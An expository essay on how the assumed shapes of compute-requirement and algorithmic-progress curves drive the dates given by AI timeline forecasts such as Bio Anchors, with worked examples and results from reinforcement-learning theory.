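# Functional-form uncertainty in forecasts of AI training requirements

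## How a training-compute estimate becomes a forecast date

AI timelines are forecasts of when AI systems will reach a stated level of ability, often the ability to do most of the mental work that people do. Some of these forecasts are based on computing power. The forecaster estimates how much computation it would take to train a system for a hard task and how fast the available computation is growing, then finds the year in which the available computation meets the requirement. That year depends on numbers, such as the yearly growth of computing budgets, and on the shapes of two curves, which describe how the requirement rises as tasks get harder and how it falls as algorithms improve. Such a shape is called a functional form, and it may be linear, logarithmic, a power law or exponential. Two forecasters who agree on every measured number can still forecast dates in different decades if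 they choose different functional forms.

The method goes back to the 1980s. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg pioneered it by asking when computers would match the operations per second of a human brain. In 1988 Moravec predicted human-level AI for 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Around 2000, Kurzweil and Legg each predicted the late 2020s. Later forecasters asked how much computation it takes to train such a system, rather than to run one.

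Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, grants that extrapolating from current AI capabilities is often the more reliable method for tasks that AI systems already perform at some minimal level. For tasks they cannot do at all, he argues that it is better to reason from how difficult the task is and what resources it demands. Forecasters cannot fit a curve to results on tasks that no system performs, so they have to take the form of the curve from another source.

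### Training compute and scaling laws

Training a neural network means running data through it and repeatedly adjusting its parameters, a large set of numbers, to improve its predictions. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (one FLOP is one operation). Developers often don't publish this figure, so outsiders estimate it by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the running time and a utilization rate, which the research group Epoch AI puts at around 30 to 50% for large runs. For a given type of network, training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of data.

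A scaling law is a fitted curve that gives a model's performance from its size, its data or its training compute. Epoch AI built a timelines model in 2023 on one that Hoffmann and colleagues had estimated the year before:

L = L∞ + A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β)

Here L is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next piece of text. N is the number of parameters and D the amount of data, and the central estimates of the exponents α and β are 0.34 and 0.28. L∞ is a floor that no amount of scaling removes, and the rest is the reducible loss. If a developer splits a compute budget C between parameters and data to minimize the loss, the two terms shrink together and the law becomes a power law plus a constant, L = L∞ + k·C^(−γ), with γ = αβ/(α+β), or about 0.15. Halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times the compute. Solving for C gives the compute needed to reach a loss L, C = (k/(L −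 L∞))^6.5.

That is the compute required to reach a given loss. Even if the law behind it is measured, forecasting when AI could do a job requires an unmeasured assumption that connects prediction error to the job. Epoch AI used the number of tokens (word fragments) a human judge would need to read before reliably telling the model's output from an expert's. An internal poll put this at between 2,000 and 222,000 tokens for work that would transform the economy, a range anchored to the length of a scientific manuscript. A second polled number, for how many times slower people are than an ideal statistical judge, had a median of 53. Epoch AI described it as perhaps the most subjective of all its parameters.

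### From a requirement to a date

Forecasters usually combine growth in training budgets and improvements in algorithms into a single quantity called effective compute, which is physical training compute multiplied by a factor for how much algorithms have improved since a reference date. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives figures for an example. OpenAI's GPT-2 took about 1.9×10²¹ FLOP to train and GPT-4 about 2.1×10²⁵, roughly 10,000 times as much. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year over the four years between the two models, their efficiency rose by a factor of about 80, and effective compute rose by a factor of roughly 800,000.

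Write R(d) for the training requirement of a task of difficulty d, counted in FLOP at the algorithms of the reference date. Let E₀ be the effective compute of the largest training run today and g the factor by which it grows each year. The task comes within reach when E₀·gᵗ = R(d), which gives the crossing date

t = log(R(d)/E₀) / log g

with t in years from now. The requirement enters through its logarithm, so each extra order of magnitude (a factor of ten) in R delays the date by the same amount, 1/log₁₀ g years. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, multiply 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for larger investment and 3 for better algorithms, and round the product down to a tenfold increase a year. At that rate an error of ten in the requirement costs one year. At a growth factor of 2.5 it costs two and a half.

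Published models let the growth rate g vary. Epoch AI's model multiplies investment, FLOP per dollar and an algorithmic factor in each simulated year, and records the first year in which the product exceeds the requirement. The probability that the requirement is met by a given year is the share of simulations that have crossed it by then. The model caps spending at a set share of world output, and algorithmic gains level off at a ceiling whose median is about five orders of magnitude. Other models also let g respond to the AI systems themselves as they take over research. All of these models use the same crossing condition.

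### Bio Anchors

The best-known forecast of this type is a long draft report from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, usually called Bio Anchors. In it Ajeya Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asked when it would become affordable to train a "transformative" model, one whose copies would together change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. (TAI stands for transformative AI.) Since nobody can measure the training requirement of such a model, she looked to biology for reference points. Her central hypotheses take a neural network somewhat more powerful than a human brain and compute its requirement as a product:

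Training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

F is the computation the model performs per subjective second, the time it takes to process as much as a person does in one second. Cotra centered F on 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten times her central estimate for the brain. P is the number of parameters. Existing networks perform between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter each time they process an input, and she guessed that a transformative model would process an input between 0.1 and 10 times per second. Leaning toward the upper part of the resulting range of FLOP per parameter per second, she set P at about 3×10¹⁴, slightly below the number of synapses in the brain. The last factor, K·P^α, is the number of data points, and her central estimate is 1,700·P^0.8. For 3×10¹⁴ parameters, that is about 6.5×10¹⁴ data points, or about two per parameter.

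H is the effective horizon length, the amount of data the model must process before one can tell whether a small change to it has made it better or worse. This may be a single word for predicting the next word, but could be a year of experience for running a company. Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty and considered everything from one subjective second to several subjective years plausible. She therefore split the range into three variants, each spanning three orders of magnitude, and used them alongside three other anchors.

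| Anchor | Effective horizon length | Median requirement (FLOP, 2020 algorithms) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | not used | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 1 to 1,000 seconds | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | 1 to 32 years | 3×10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 17 minutes to 12 days | 3×10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
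| Evolution | not used | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is too low. For example, the medium variant has a median horizon of 8.8 hours, or about 32,000 seconds, which gives 10¹⁶ × 32,000 × 6.5×10¹⁴ = 2×10³⁵ FLOP. The median in the table is about seven times lower because it comes from a simulation that draws each factor from a distribution.

Cotra saw a case for a long horizon because she thought a transformative model would have to pick up new skills about as efficiently as a person does. Evolution selected for that ability over generations that lasted months or years, so it might take a comparable stretch of experience to see which of two models learns better. But she also listed several reasons a shorter horizon might be enough. People can reward a model for steps that usually lead to good results later, and long chains of reasoning break down into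 short ones. OpenAI's bot for the video game Dota also learned strong play with a horizon of about two minutes, although a match takes about twenty.

On the supply side, as Epoch AI summarizes the report, algorithmic efficiency doubles every two to three years, the price of computation halves every two and a half years, and spending after 2025 doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the largest country. Together, these trends give a growth factor of about 2.5 a year until any of the caps is reached. At that rate, the seven orders of magnitude between the short and long variants correspond to about 18 years. Cotra's overall median was 2050, which now looks late, mainly because algorithms improved much faster than she assumed, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*.

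### Two forms that nobody had measured

Cotra put wide distributions on nearly every factor in her product, but she took the multiplicative form as given. That form implies that doubling H doubles the requirement, which is a strong assumption. It should hold in some cases. For example, if a blank frame is added after every frame of a video game, a learner has to process twice as many frames to get the same information. It is much less clear whether a year-long project relates to a minute-long one in the same way.

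*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, by a researcher at Epoch AI, examines this claim, defining the horizon as the length of the feedback loops in a task. These loops last less than a second for balancing a pole and months or years for running a company, a gap of up to eight orders of magnitude. If a developer does most of the training on short tasks and only a little on long ones, the naive linear rule overestimates the training requirement for the long task. The post is mildly favorable to the hypothesis for direct training, where a model practices only the target task, but expresses doubt that anyone can use it for numerical forecasts, because horizons are so hard to measure.

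Cotra had seen part of this problem. Real tasks mix skills with different horizons, and she sketched three ways the mixture might average out: the short-horizon skills account for most of the compute, the long-horizon ones do, or the share of training data falls exponentially as the horizon lengthens. In the third case, suppose a fraction q of the data goes to the shortest skills, the same fraction of what is left goes to the next shortest, and so on up to 32 years. The effective horizon is then 4.4 years if q is 0.2 and 15 minutes if q is 0.8. So even within this one form, the compute requirement varies by five orders of magnitude depending on q, which has not been measured, and I know of no principled way to choose it.

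The other assumed form is for algorithmic progress, which in Bio Anchors divides the requirement by a constant factor in each period, up to a cap. Astral Codex Ten reprints the passage where Cotra derives the rate. Her main source was a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained six image classifiers dating from 2012 to 2019 and counted the FLOP each needed to match AlexNet, the landmark 2012 classifier. The newest needed 44 times less than AlexNet had, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra lengthened the halving time to between two and three years, reasoning that researchers can optimize for a narrow benchmark more easily than for a transformative task. She added that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends".

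All six classifiers had the same fixed target, so the series can show how fast progress toward that target was, but not whether progress toward a harder one would have been as fast. If every requirement falls by the same factor, the whole curve R(d) slides down and keeps its shape. But suppose the requirement is proportional to d² and a better algorithm makes it proportional to d^1.5. The saving is then a factor of 10 at d = 100 and a factor of 100 at d = 10,000, so no single multiplier describes it.

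The single multiplier is nevertheless standard. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, write the length of task a model can do as Y = F(AC), where C is training compute, A the algorithmic multiplier and F an unspecified function. They infer that F is a power law only from the steady growth rates of task length and research compute, but they assume the product AC from the start. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also assumes this product, and lists estimates of algorithmic efficiency at several scales as the ideal new data. Such estimates would show whether algorithms and compute are interchangeable.

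### Uncertain numbers and uncertain forms

Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the numbers in a formula whose shape is settled. For example, *The Closing Window* (2026) reports estimates of algorithmic progress ranging from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. If physical compute grows fourfold a year, the combined growth factor g is between 12 and 240, and a requirement nine orders of magnitude away is met in about four to eight years. A twentyfold range in the estimates therefore produces only about a twofold range in the time needed to meet the requirement.

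Exponents are also parameters, and errors in them can matter more. If α in Bio Anchors is raised from 0.8 to 1 and K is refitted so that both curves agree at the 175 billion parameters of GPT-3, the largest language model OpenAI had trained by mid-2020, the data requirement for 3×10¹⁴ parameters rises by a factor of about four. With K left unchanged, it would rise by a factor of nearly 800, but anyone who changed the exponent would refit K to the models on record. Existing data constrain the curve near the model sizes they cover, and the error grows with distance from those sizes.

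Functional-form uncertainty is doubt about the shape of the curve. More measurements in the familiar range may not remove it, because a straight line, a power law and the early part of an exponential can run close together there and separate later. For AI as a whole, Genewein and colleagues allow for exponential growth in effective compute to produce linear growth in capability, exponential growth, or anything in between. Growth in capability would be linear if each equal step took a constant multiple of effective compute, and exponential if capability rose in proportion to effective compute.

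A wide enough distribution over R can cover uncertainty about the curve when the forecast concerns a single task at a single date, because R is then just one unknown number and it doesn't matter which curve it came from. A commenter under *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post in which Cotra released her report, argued along these lines that her framework makes hardly any assumptions, since someone who doubts her trend can substitute another and still use the model. This defense is weaker when the forecaster wants to learn from events. If a system masters hour-long tasks at some level of compute, how far this should shift the estimate for month-long tasks depends entirely on the curve between them, which a broad distribution over the end point does not supply.

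### What "difficulty" measures

So far, d has stood for difficulty without a unit, but the literature measures difficulty in at least four units. One is task length, the time a skilled person needs to complete the task. The evaluation group METR uses it to report an AI system's time horizon, which is the length of task the system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. This differs from Cotra's effective horizon length because a long task can still give frequent feedback. For example, a programming job that takes a person eight hours may return an error message every minute.

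Another measure is the number of steps that depend on one another, where a mistake in one spoils the rest. *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* isolates step count by using tasks that share the same decision rules and reasoning and differ only in how many actions they take to finish. A third measure, and the closest to H, is how rare feedback is.

The last is a position on a scale built from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines results from many benchmarks into one capability estimate per model. The units of such a scale are partly a matter of convention, and the functional form of the compute requirement depends on them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* defines capability as e raised to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale of this kind, and uses an elasticity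 of 6.5, meaning that 1% more training compute goes with about 6.5% more capability. The compute requirement is then exponential in the score, with each additional point multiplying it by about 1.17 and ten points by about 4.7. As a function of capability, the same requirement is a power law with an exponent of about 0.15, so doubling capability takes only about 11% more compute.

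## What linear, logarithmic and exponential requirements do to the date

An invented example shows how much the forecast date depends on the shape of the curve. Suppose a developer has measured two training requirements: 1 unit of effective compute for a task that takes a skilled person 1 hour, and 2 units for a 2-hour task. The developer has 1 unit today, and its supply grows tenfold each year. When can it train a system for a 1,000-hour task, about half a year of full-time work?

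At least three simple curves pass through both measurements. In the logarithmic curve, R = 1 + log₂(d), each doubling of the task's length d adds one unit to the requirement R. In the linear curve, R = d, each extra hour adds one unit. In the exponential curve, R = 2^(d−1), each extra hour doubles the requirement.

| Task length | Logarithmic | Linear | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 | 1 | 1 |
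| 1.5 hours | 1.58 | 1.5 | 1.41 |
| 2 hours | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 hours | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| 8 hours | 4 | 8 | 128 |
| 1,000 hours | about 11 | 1,000 | about 10³⁰¹ |
| Wait for the 1,000-hour task | 1 year | 3 years | 301 years |

At tenfold growth, the wait in years is the number of orders of magnitude between the requirement and today's compute.

The curves also differ in how quickly the longest feasible task grows. After one year the developer has 10 units of compute, which is enough for a 512-hour task on the logarithmic curve, a 10-hour task on the linear curve and a 4.3-hour task on the exponential curve. Compute grows tenfold every year, and so does the longest feasible task on the linear curve, but on the exponential curve that task lengthens by only about 3.3 hours a year.

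### Why nearby data cannot separate the curves

Between 1 and 2 hours, the logarithmic and exponential curves are at most 13% apart, and the linear curve stays within about 6% of both. Outsiders' estimates of training compute are much less precise than that. The usual range for chip utilization, 30 to 50%, can alone change an estimate by a factor of 1.7. Averaging many measurements would help if their errors were independent, but it couldn't rule out a curve that bends beyond 2 hours. One good measurement at 8 hours would be more useful, since the logarithmic, linear and exponential requirements there are 4, 8 and 128 units.

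Researchers meet a milder version of the problem when they fit scaling laws to real training runs. Many train every model at the same ratio of data to parameters, for example 20 tokens per parameter, so model size and data rise together. The law's two exponents are also nearly equal, so the fit can determine the sum of the model-size and data terms but says little about the size of each. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, call such a fit "sloppy", because many different values of the law's constants match the training runs equally well but give different predictions at other ratios. In their experiments with models of 5 to 77 million parameters, designs with more varied ratios predicted held-out models better in 97.3% of comparisons. Of 24 published designs they checked, 13 failed their test for a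 well-determined fit, most by less than a factor of four. A forecast based on a sloppy fit may still be fine if future developers keep to the same ratio, but it is less safe if they run short of text and have to change it.

The floor of the scaling law creates another ambiguity. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) fits a power law plus a constant, the floor, to one set of runs, and the fitted exponent changes with the limit placed on the floor. The measured losses also curve in a way that a single power law misses, so its fit puts the loss too high at large scales. A forecaster who used that fit would overestimate the compute needed for a given loss.

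Rival laws for the loss may give dates that differ by months when they are extrapolated over a modest distance. *Skaling* (2026) refits several laws on the cheaper runs in a large set of training experiments and uses them to predict the loss of 112 expensive ones. The law it proposes has an average error of 0.60%, and the standard law of Hoffmann and colleagues has an error 3.9 times as large, or about 2.3%. These small errors grow when a forecaster converts loss into compute. Suppose the loss is 2.0, of which 0.3 is reducible. An error of 2.3% is then about 15% of the reducible loss, and since the compute requirement varies as roughly the 6.5th power of the reducible loss, it changes by a factor of about 2.5. At tenfold growth a year, that is five months. The invented curves disagree by centuries because their shapes have much less in common and because 1,000 hours is 500 times the longest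 task measured.

### Errors in coefficients and exponents

Even when the functional form is right, errors in its parameters affect the forecast dates in different ways. Suppose the requirement R follows a power law in task length d, R = c·d^a. If the estimate of c is three times too low, every estimated requirement is also three times too low. At tenfold annual growth, every date then slips by about six months, whether the task takes 2 hours or 1,000.

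The effect of an error in the exponent a grows with the distance extrapolated. Suppose the true exponent is 1.2, the forecaster uses 1, and both curves agree at 1 hour. The forecast requirement is then too low by a factor of 1.6 for a 10-hour task, 4 for a 1,000-hour task and 16 for a million-hour task. The error in orders of magnitude is the error in the exponent times the base-10 logarithm of the distance extrapolated. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, illustrate this with synthetic training runs, where the uncertainty band around the forecast widens steadily beyond the last run. They draw the band assuming that the power law and its floor are correct, so it leaves out uncertainty about the functional form.

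The same rule applies to trends over time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR notes that long-range forecasts of the time horizon are much more sensitive to the doubling rate than to constant factors. If the horizon doubles every seven months, a factor-of-two error in today's horizon moves any later milestone by seven months. But if the doubling time is really five months, going from 1 hour to 10 hours takes 17 months instead of 23, and reaching 1,000 hours takes 50 instead of 70.

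In Bio Anchors' formula for the number of data points, K·P^α, the effect of changing the exponent depends on where the old and new curves meet. If K stays fixed, they meet at a model with one parameter, which is not a realistic size. Raising the exponent from 0.8 to 1.0 then adds 0.2 × 14 = 2.8 orders of magnitude to the data requirement for a model with, say, 10¹⁴ parameters. If both curves have to agree with a measurement at 10¹¹ parameters, the same change adds only 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 orders of magnitude.

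Cotra saw a version of this effect in her genome anchor, which assumes a model with only about 7.5×10⁸ parameters, one for each byte of the human genome. She wrote that uncertainty about the exponent widened that estimate less because researchers were already training models of similar size. With the curve held fixed at 10¹¹ parameters, raising the exponent to 1.0 would lower the genome anchor's data requirement by only 0.4 orders of magnitude.

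Forecasts that start from a target loss are also sensitive to the scaling law's exponent, because the forecaster has to invert the law and the exponent is small. By Zhao and Ren's formula, halving the reducible loss multiplies the required compute by 2^(1/γ), where γ is the exponent on compute. That is a factor of 76 if γ is 0.16 and 141 if it is 0.14. For a tenfold reduction in that loss, the same 0.02 difference in γ changes the requirement by 0.9 orders of magnitude.

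An error in the floor can distort the forecast more. If a forecaster aims for a loss 0.10 above the assumed floor and the true floor is 0.05 higher, the reducible loss is half what the forecaster thought, and the compute requirement is about 90 times larger. If the true floor is 0.10 higher, no amount of compute can reach the target.

### A dispute over exponents from 0.3 to 1.6

*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, a post by Villalobos of Epoch AI, graphs published exponents for how data should grow with model size, and they vary widely. One commenter on the post took the range to be about 0.3 to 1.6 and worked out what it would mean for Bio Anchors. He split Cotra's median, which he remembered as about 10³⁵ FLOP, into 10¹⁶ for computation per subjective second, 10⁵ for the horizon and 10¹⁴ for the number of data points. He estimated that an exponent of 0.3 would cut the data points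 to about 10⁷ and an exponent of 1.6 would raise them to about 10²⁴. He put the resulting uncertainty at around 15 orders of magnitude and asked whether Villalobos was arguing that forecasters should look for a better method.

Villalobos replied that this was a reasonable argument but not quite his. He considered the published measurements noisy, and found the theoretical arguments convincing enough that he still gave more than even odds to an exponent of 1, which means data grows in proportion to parameters. He thought the coefficient for horizon length, the factor of 10⁵ in the commenter's calculation, was harder to estimate. One method is to fit scaling laws for the task, but he thought only a handful of organizations could do the careful experiments this requires, and only for known training methods. The other is to reason about the length of the task's feedback loops. A naive estimate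 of this kind is probably too high, because someone learning to run a company, for example, gets much of the relevant feedback in far less than months or years. He recommended keeping Cotra's broad distribution over horizons and perhaps leaning toward the shorter ones.

The commenter's figure of 15 orders of magnitude assumes that the coefficient K stays roughly the same. If all the curves must instead agree at 10¹¹ parameters, exponents from 0.3 to 1.6 give data requirements at 10¹⁴ parameters that differ by 1.3 × 3, or about 4 orders of magnitude. Cotra's plausible range for the horizon, from one second to about 32 years, spans nine orders of magnitude. On these figures, Villalobos was right that the horizon is the larger problem, even though an error in the coefficient doesn't grow with the distance extrapolated.

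But the horizon is a fixed coefficient only for a single task. To compare short tasks with long ones, forecasters need to know how the requirement changes as the horizon lengthens, which is again a question of functional form. The commenter came close to raising this question at the end of the exchange, when he said it was plausible that longer-horizon tasks need fewer data points, especially when developers first train a model to imitate people and then fine-tune it. He said this was a big part of why his timelines were much shorter than Cotra's.

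### Fast, slow and slowing growth

A gap in the requirement adds more years when compute grows slowly. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives three growth rates that can serve as examples. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023. Chip performance per dollar improves by a factor of 1.49 a year, which is about how fast a developer's computing power would grow on a flat budget. These rates leave out better algorithms, which would bring the date forward in every column of the table below if they divided all requirements by the same factor.

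| Gap to close | Tenfold a year | 5-fold | 2.5-fold | 1.49-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic curve, 1,000 hours | 1.0 years | 1.5 | 2.6 | 6.0 |
| Linear curve, 1,000 hours | 3.0 years | 4.3 | 7.5 | 17 |
| Exponential curve, 1,000 hours | 301 years | 430 | 756 | 1,740 |
| Data exponent 1.0 instead of 0.8, K fixed | 2.8 years | 4.0 | 7.0 | 16 |
| The same, pinned at 10¹¹ parameters | 0.6 years | 0.9 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

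Growth may also slow partway. The leading laboratories have expanded faster than the chip industry by taking a larger share of the world's chips, and Epoch AI expects that within a few years their growth could become more closely tied to total production. Longer construction times could slow them further. In September 2025 Epoch AI estimated that each tenfold increase in a laboratory's compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and deploying the result, since larger projects need new data centers, then power plants, and eventually chip factories. OpenAI's stock of compute was then worth over $15 billion and growing 2.2-fold a year. Simple extrapolation would take it to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but the longer lead times would delay that to about 2035.

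A slowdown of this kind delays hard tasks more than easy ones. Whitfill and colleagues assume that the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to that of compute, and combine this with OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI systems then complete month-long tasks at a 50% success rate in 2033, instead of 2029 on the simple trend. At an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. The 80% horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon at any given time, so it has more left to grow when the slowdown begins. The calculation starts from the trend of 2019 to 2025, when the horizon doubled about every seven months. A faster trend would shorten the delays because the horizon would be longer when the slowdown began.

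If growth in effective compute fades to zero, some requirements are never met. Suppose the invented developer's effective compute grows by one order of magnitude in the first year, 0.8 in the second, 0.64 in the third, and so on. Total growth can never exceed five orders of magnitude. The 1,000-hour task then arrives after about 1 year on the logarithmic curve and 4.1 years on the linear curve, but never on the exponential curve, where the longest feasible task levels off at 17.6 hours. Smaller errors can also put the task out of reach. On the linear curve, an extra 0.6 orders of magnitude delays the task by about a year and a half, but an extra 2.8 raises the requirement to 5.8 orders of magnitude, which is above the limit.

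All three curves rise without limit, so a system that could handle tasks of any length would need infinite compute. Some forecasters expect advanced AI to have this ability, and METR points out that an "infinite" time horizon would mean that a system can finish arbitrarily long tasks, not that it can do everything. A fourth curve, R = 3 − 2/d, also passes through both of the developer's measurements but levels off at 3 units, which would be enough compute for tasks of any length. At tenfold growth, the developer would reach that level in under six months.

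### Mixing forms in one forecast

A forecaster who is unsure which curve is right can give each one a probability. With steady tenfold annual growth, the 1,000-hour task arrives after 1 year on the logarithmic curve, 3 years on the linear curve and 301 years on the exponential curve. If the three curves are equally likely, the median is 3 years and the mean is about 102 years, although none of the curves gives a date near the mean.

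If the forecaster raises the exponential curve's weight to 55% and splits the rest evenly, the median jumps to 301 years. Most of the jump comes from moving the weight from 49% to 51%, which shifts the median by 298 years but the mean by only about 6. Two people with nearly the same beliefs could therefore publish medians centuries apart. The probability of success by a given year is a steadier figure to report. For example, the chance of having the 1,000-hour system within three years falls from 67% with equal weights to 45% when the exponential curve gets 55%.

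Widening the error bars on one curve to allow for a 10% error in either direction in each of the two measurements does not produce the dates that the other curves give. Refitted to the most extreme combinations of these errors, the logarithmic curve gives dates between 0.9 and 1.1 years and the exponential curve between 214 and 388 years. The linear curve, refitted as a power law so that its exponent can vary, gives 2.2 to 3.8 years. These ranges do not overlap.

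Much wider errors do not reproduce the mixture either. A bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centered on the linear requirement of 1,000 units, would need a standard deviation of about 690 orders of magnitude to put a third of its probability beyond 300 years. Nearly half of the probability would then fall on requirements below 1 unit, which would mean that the developer could train the system today. Another sixth would fall between 4 and 300 years, where the mixture puts none.

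A forecaster using a mixture of curves can also rule some out by measuring what easier tasks require. If the 8-hour task needs 8 units, only the linear curve fits, and the forecast date for the 1,000-hour task is 3 years after the starting date. If it needs 128 units, only the exponential curve fits, and the forecast date is 301 years after the starting date.

Bio Anchors is a real mixture, and Cotra also updated its anchors on past training runs. DeepMind had trained AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game StarCraft, with about 10²³ FLOP, and nobody had yet built a transformative model. She therefore gave requirements below that level a probability of about zero. She also reduced the probability of requirements from there up to 10²⁷ FLOP, because she thought companies would already have paid for training runs of that size if they expected success. These changes removed about 30% of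 the human-lifetime anchor's probability and 10% of the short-horizon anchor's. She assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century if the requirement lay above every anchor.

Epoch AI's summary gives the resulting probabilities as about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The remaining 22% is split between dates after 2100 and no date at all, so the forecast has a median but no meaningful average. The upper tail is longer than the lower one. The 10th percentile is 2031, 21 years before the computed median of 2052, while the 90th is beyond 2100. Cotra's caps on growth, including a limit of six orders of magnitude on hardware price improvements, contribute to the longer upper tail.

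However, most of this mixture varies parameter values rather than functional form. Four of the six anchors, with 75% of the weight, use the same product of factors, in which the requirement is proportional to the horizon. If the requirement instead rose with the square root of the horizon, and the two versions agreed at one second, the long-horizon median would fall from 10³⁸ FLOP to about 2×10³⁴, slightly below Cotra's original figure for the medium horizon. The gap between the short and long anchors would shrink from seven orders of magnitude to four.

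## What learning theory proves about task length and data

Bio Anchors assumes that the training requirement is proportional to the horizon. Theorists have tried to derive such relations, mainly for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. They have proved that the experience a learner needs grows exponentially with task length for some tasks. For others it grows as a power law, and the number of attempts may hardly grow. These results are consistent because they describe different tasks and learners.

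In reinforcement learning, a learner starts in some state, such as the opening position of a board game. At each step it observes the state, takes one of A available actions and moves to a new state, which may depend partly on chance. Some steps also bring a reward. The episode ends after T steps, and the learner starts over. Theorists call T the horizon. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The sample complexity of a problem is the amount of experience a learner needs to have a good chance of finding the best policy or one nearly as good. Some theorists count experience in episodes and others in steps. If every step takes a skilled person about the same time, T is proportional to task length.

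### Exponential growth in a combination lock

Suppose a learner has to press one of A buttons at each of T steps. Exactly one of the A^T possible sequences earns a reward, which comes only at the end. As with a combination lock, a sequence with one wrong press earns no more than one in which every press is wrong. With two buttons and 20 steps, a learner that presses at random needs about a million attempts (2²⁰) on average to succeed for the first time. A learner that never repeats a sequence needs about half as many.

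A cleverer algorithm cannot do much better in the worst case. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) proves that for any algorithm, there is some task with T steps and A possible actions at each step on which it needs at least T(A^T/2 − 1) steps of training to have an even chance of finding the best policy. For two actions and 20 steps, that is about 10 million training steps. Each step added to the task doubles the number of attempts needed, which delays the forecast by about 3.6 months if compute grows tenfold a year. A lock with 1,000 steps takes about 10³⁰¹ attempts, so it is as far off as the 1,000-hour task on the exponential curve.

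### A smaller number in the exponent

Standard algorithms nevertheless solve many long tasks that would be hopeless in this worst case, and Laidlaw and colleagues studied why. They found that in many video games, a learner can identify the best action by comparing how well random play goes after each one. If random play earns more reward after moving left than after moving right, left is usually the better move for an expert too.

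They built a simple algorithm on this observation. At each step of the task, it tries every possible sequence of the next k actions and follows each sequence with random play to the end of the episode, m times over. It then keeps the first action of the sequence with the highest average reward and goes on to the next step. This takes A^k·m episodes for each of the T steps, and each episode is itself T steps long. If m is written as a power of A, the total is

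steps = T²·A^h, where h = k + log_A m

They call the smallest h that works the effective horizon. It measures how much the learner has to search to recognize a good action, whereas Cotra's effective horizon length concerns feedback.

For the combination lock, h is about equal to T, because random play almost never opens the lock, so m has to be enormous. If every action along the correct sequence earns a point, h barely depends on T, whether the learner receives the points immediately or all at the end of the episode. The lock is hard because a partly correct attempt earns nothing, and delay alone does not make the requirement exponential. For the versions with points, Laidlaw and colleagues' bound works out to roughly T³ steps, up to a logarithmic factor.

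To test the idea, they listed every state of 155 tasks from Atari games and other standard benchmarks, with horizons of 10 to 200 steps, and ran two widely used algorithms, PPO and DQN, on each. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, which has three actions, the worst-case formula gives about 10²⁵ training steps, and the effective horizon gives at most about 180 million. Both algorithms needed fewer than 1.5 million. Across the tasks that PPO solved, the rank correlation with the number of training steps PPO needed was 0.81 for the effective-horizon bound and 0.24 for the worst-case bound. The effective-horizon bound was typically off by a factor of 31, compared with a factor of 70 billion for the worst-case bound.

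These tasks contained no randomness after the start. In *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) added randomness by making the game repeat the previous action a quarter of the time, and replaced the original algorithm with one that uses neural networks. The new algorithm matched PPO and DQN on 85% of the tasks that both solved, and it solved none of the tasks that both failed.

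The functional form depends on how h grows with T. If h stays fixed as tasks get longer, this algorithm's requirement grows as T². If h grows with the logarithm of T, the requirement grows as a higher power of T, and if h grows in proportion to T, the requirement grows exponentially. Researchers can calculate h exactly only when they have a complete table of a task's states, which nobody has for running a company. The measure also leaves out generalization, the ability to reuse an action that worked in one state when a similar state comes up.

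### A conjecture about long horizons and its refutation

By 2018 theorists had proved bounds for some problems in which the number of episodes hardly depended on the horizon, T. Most of this work assumed that no single step could earn more than 1/T of the largest possible total reward, which excludes tasks where one rare event determines the total. In *Open Problem* (2018), Jiang and Agarwal asked whether long horizons would be harder without such assumptions, if only the total reward of an episode were capped, at 1. They conjectured that the number of episodes would have to grow polynomially with T, even for a fixed number of states and actions, according to *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and Yang, 2021).

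Wang, Du, Yang and Kakade refuted the conjecture in 2020. Let S be the number of states and ε the amount by which the learner's reward may fall short of the best policy's. They showed that the number of episodes needed is at most (log T)³ times a polynomial in S, A and 1/ε.

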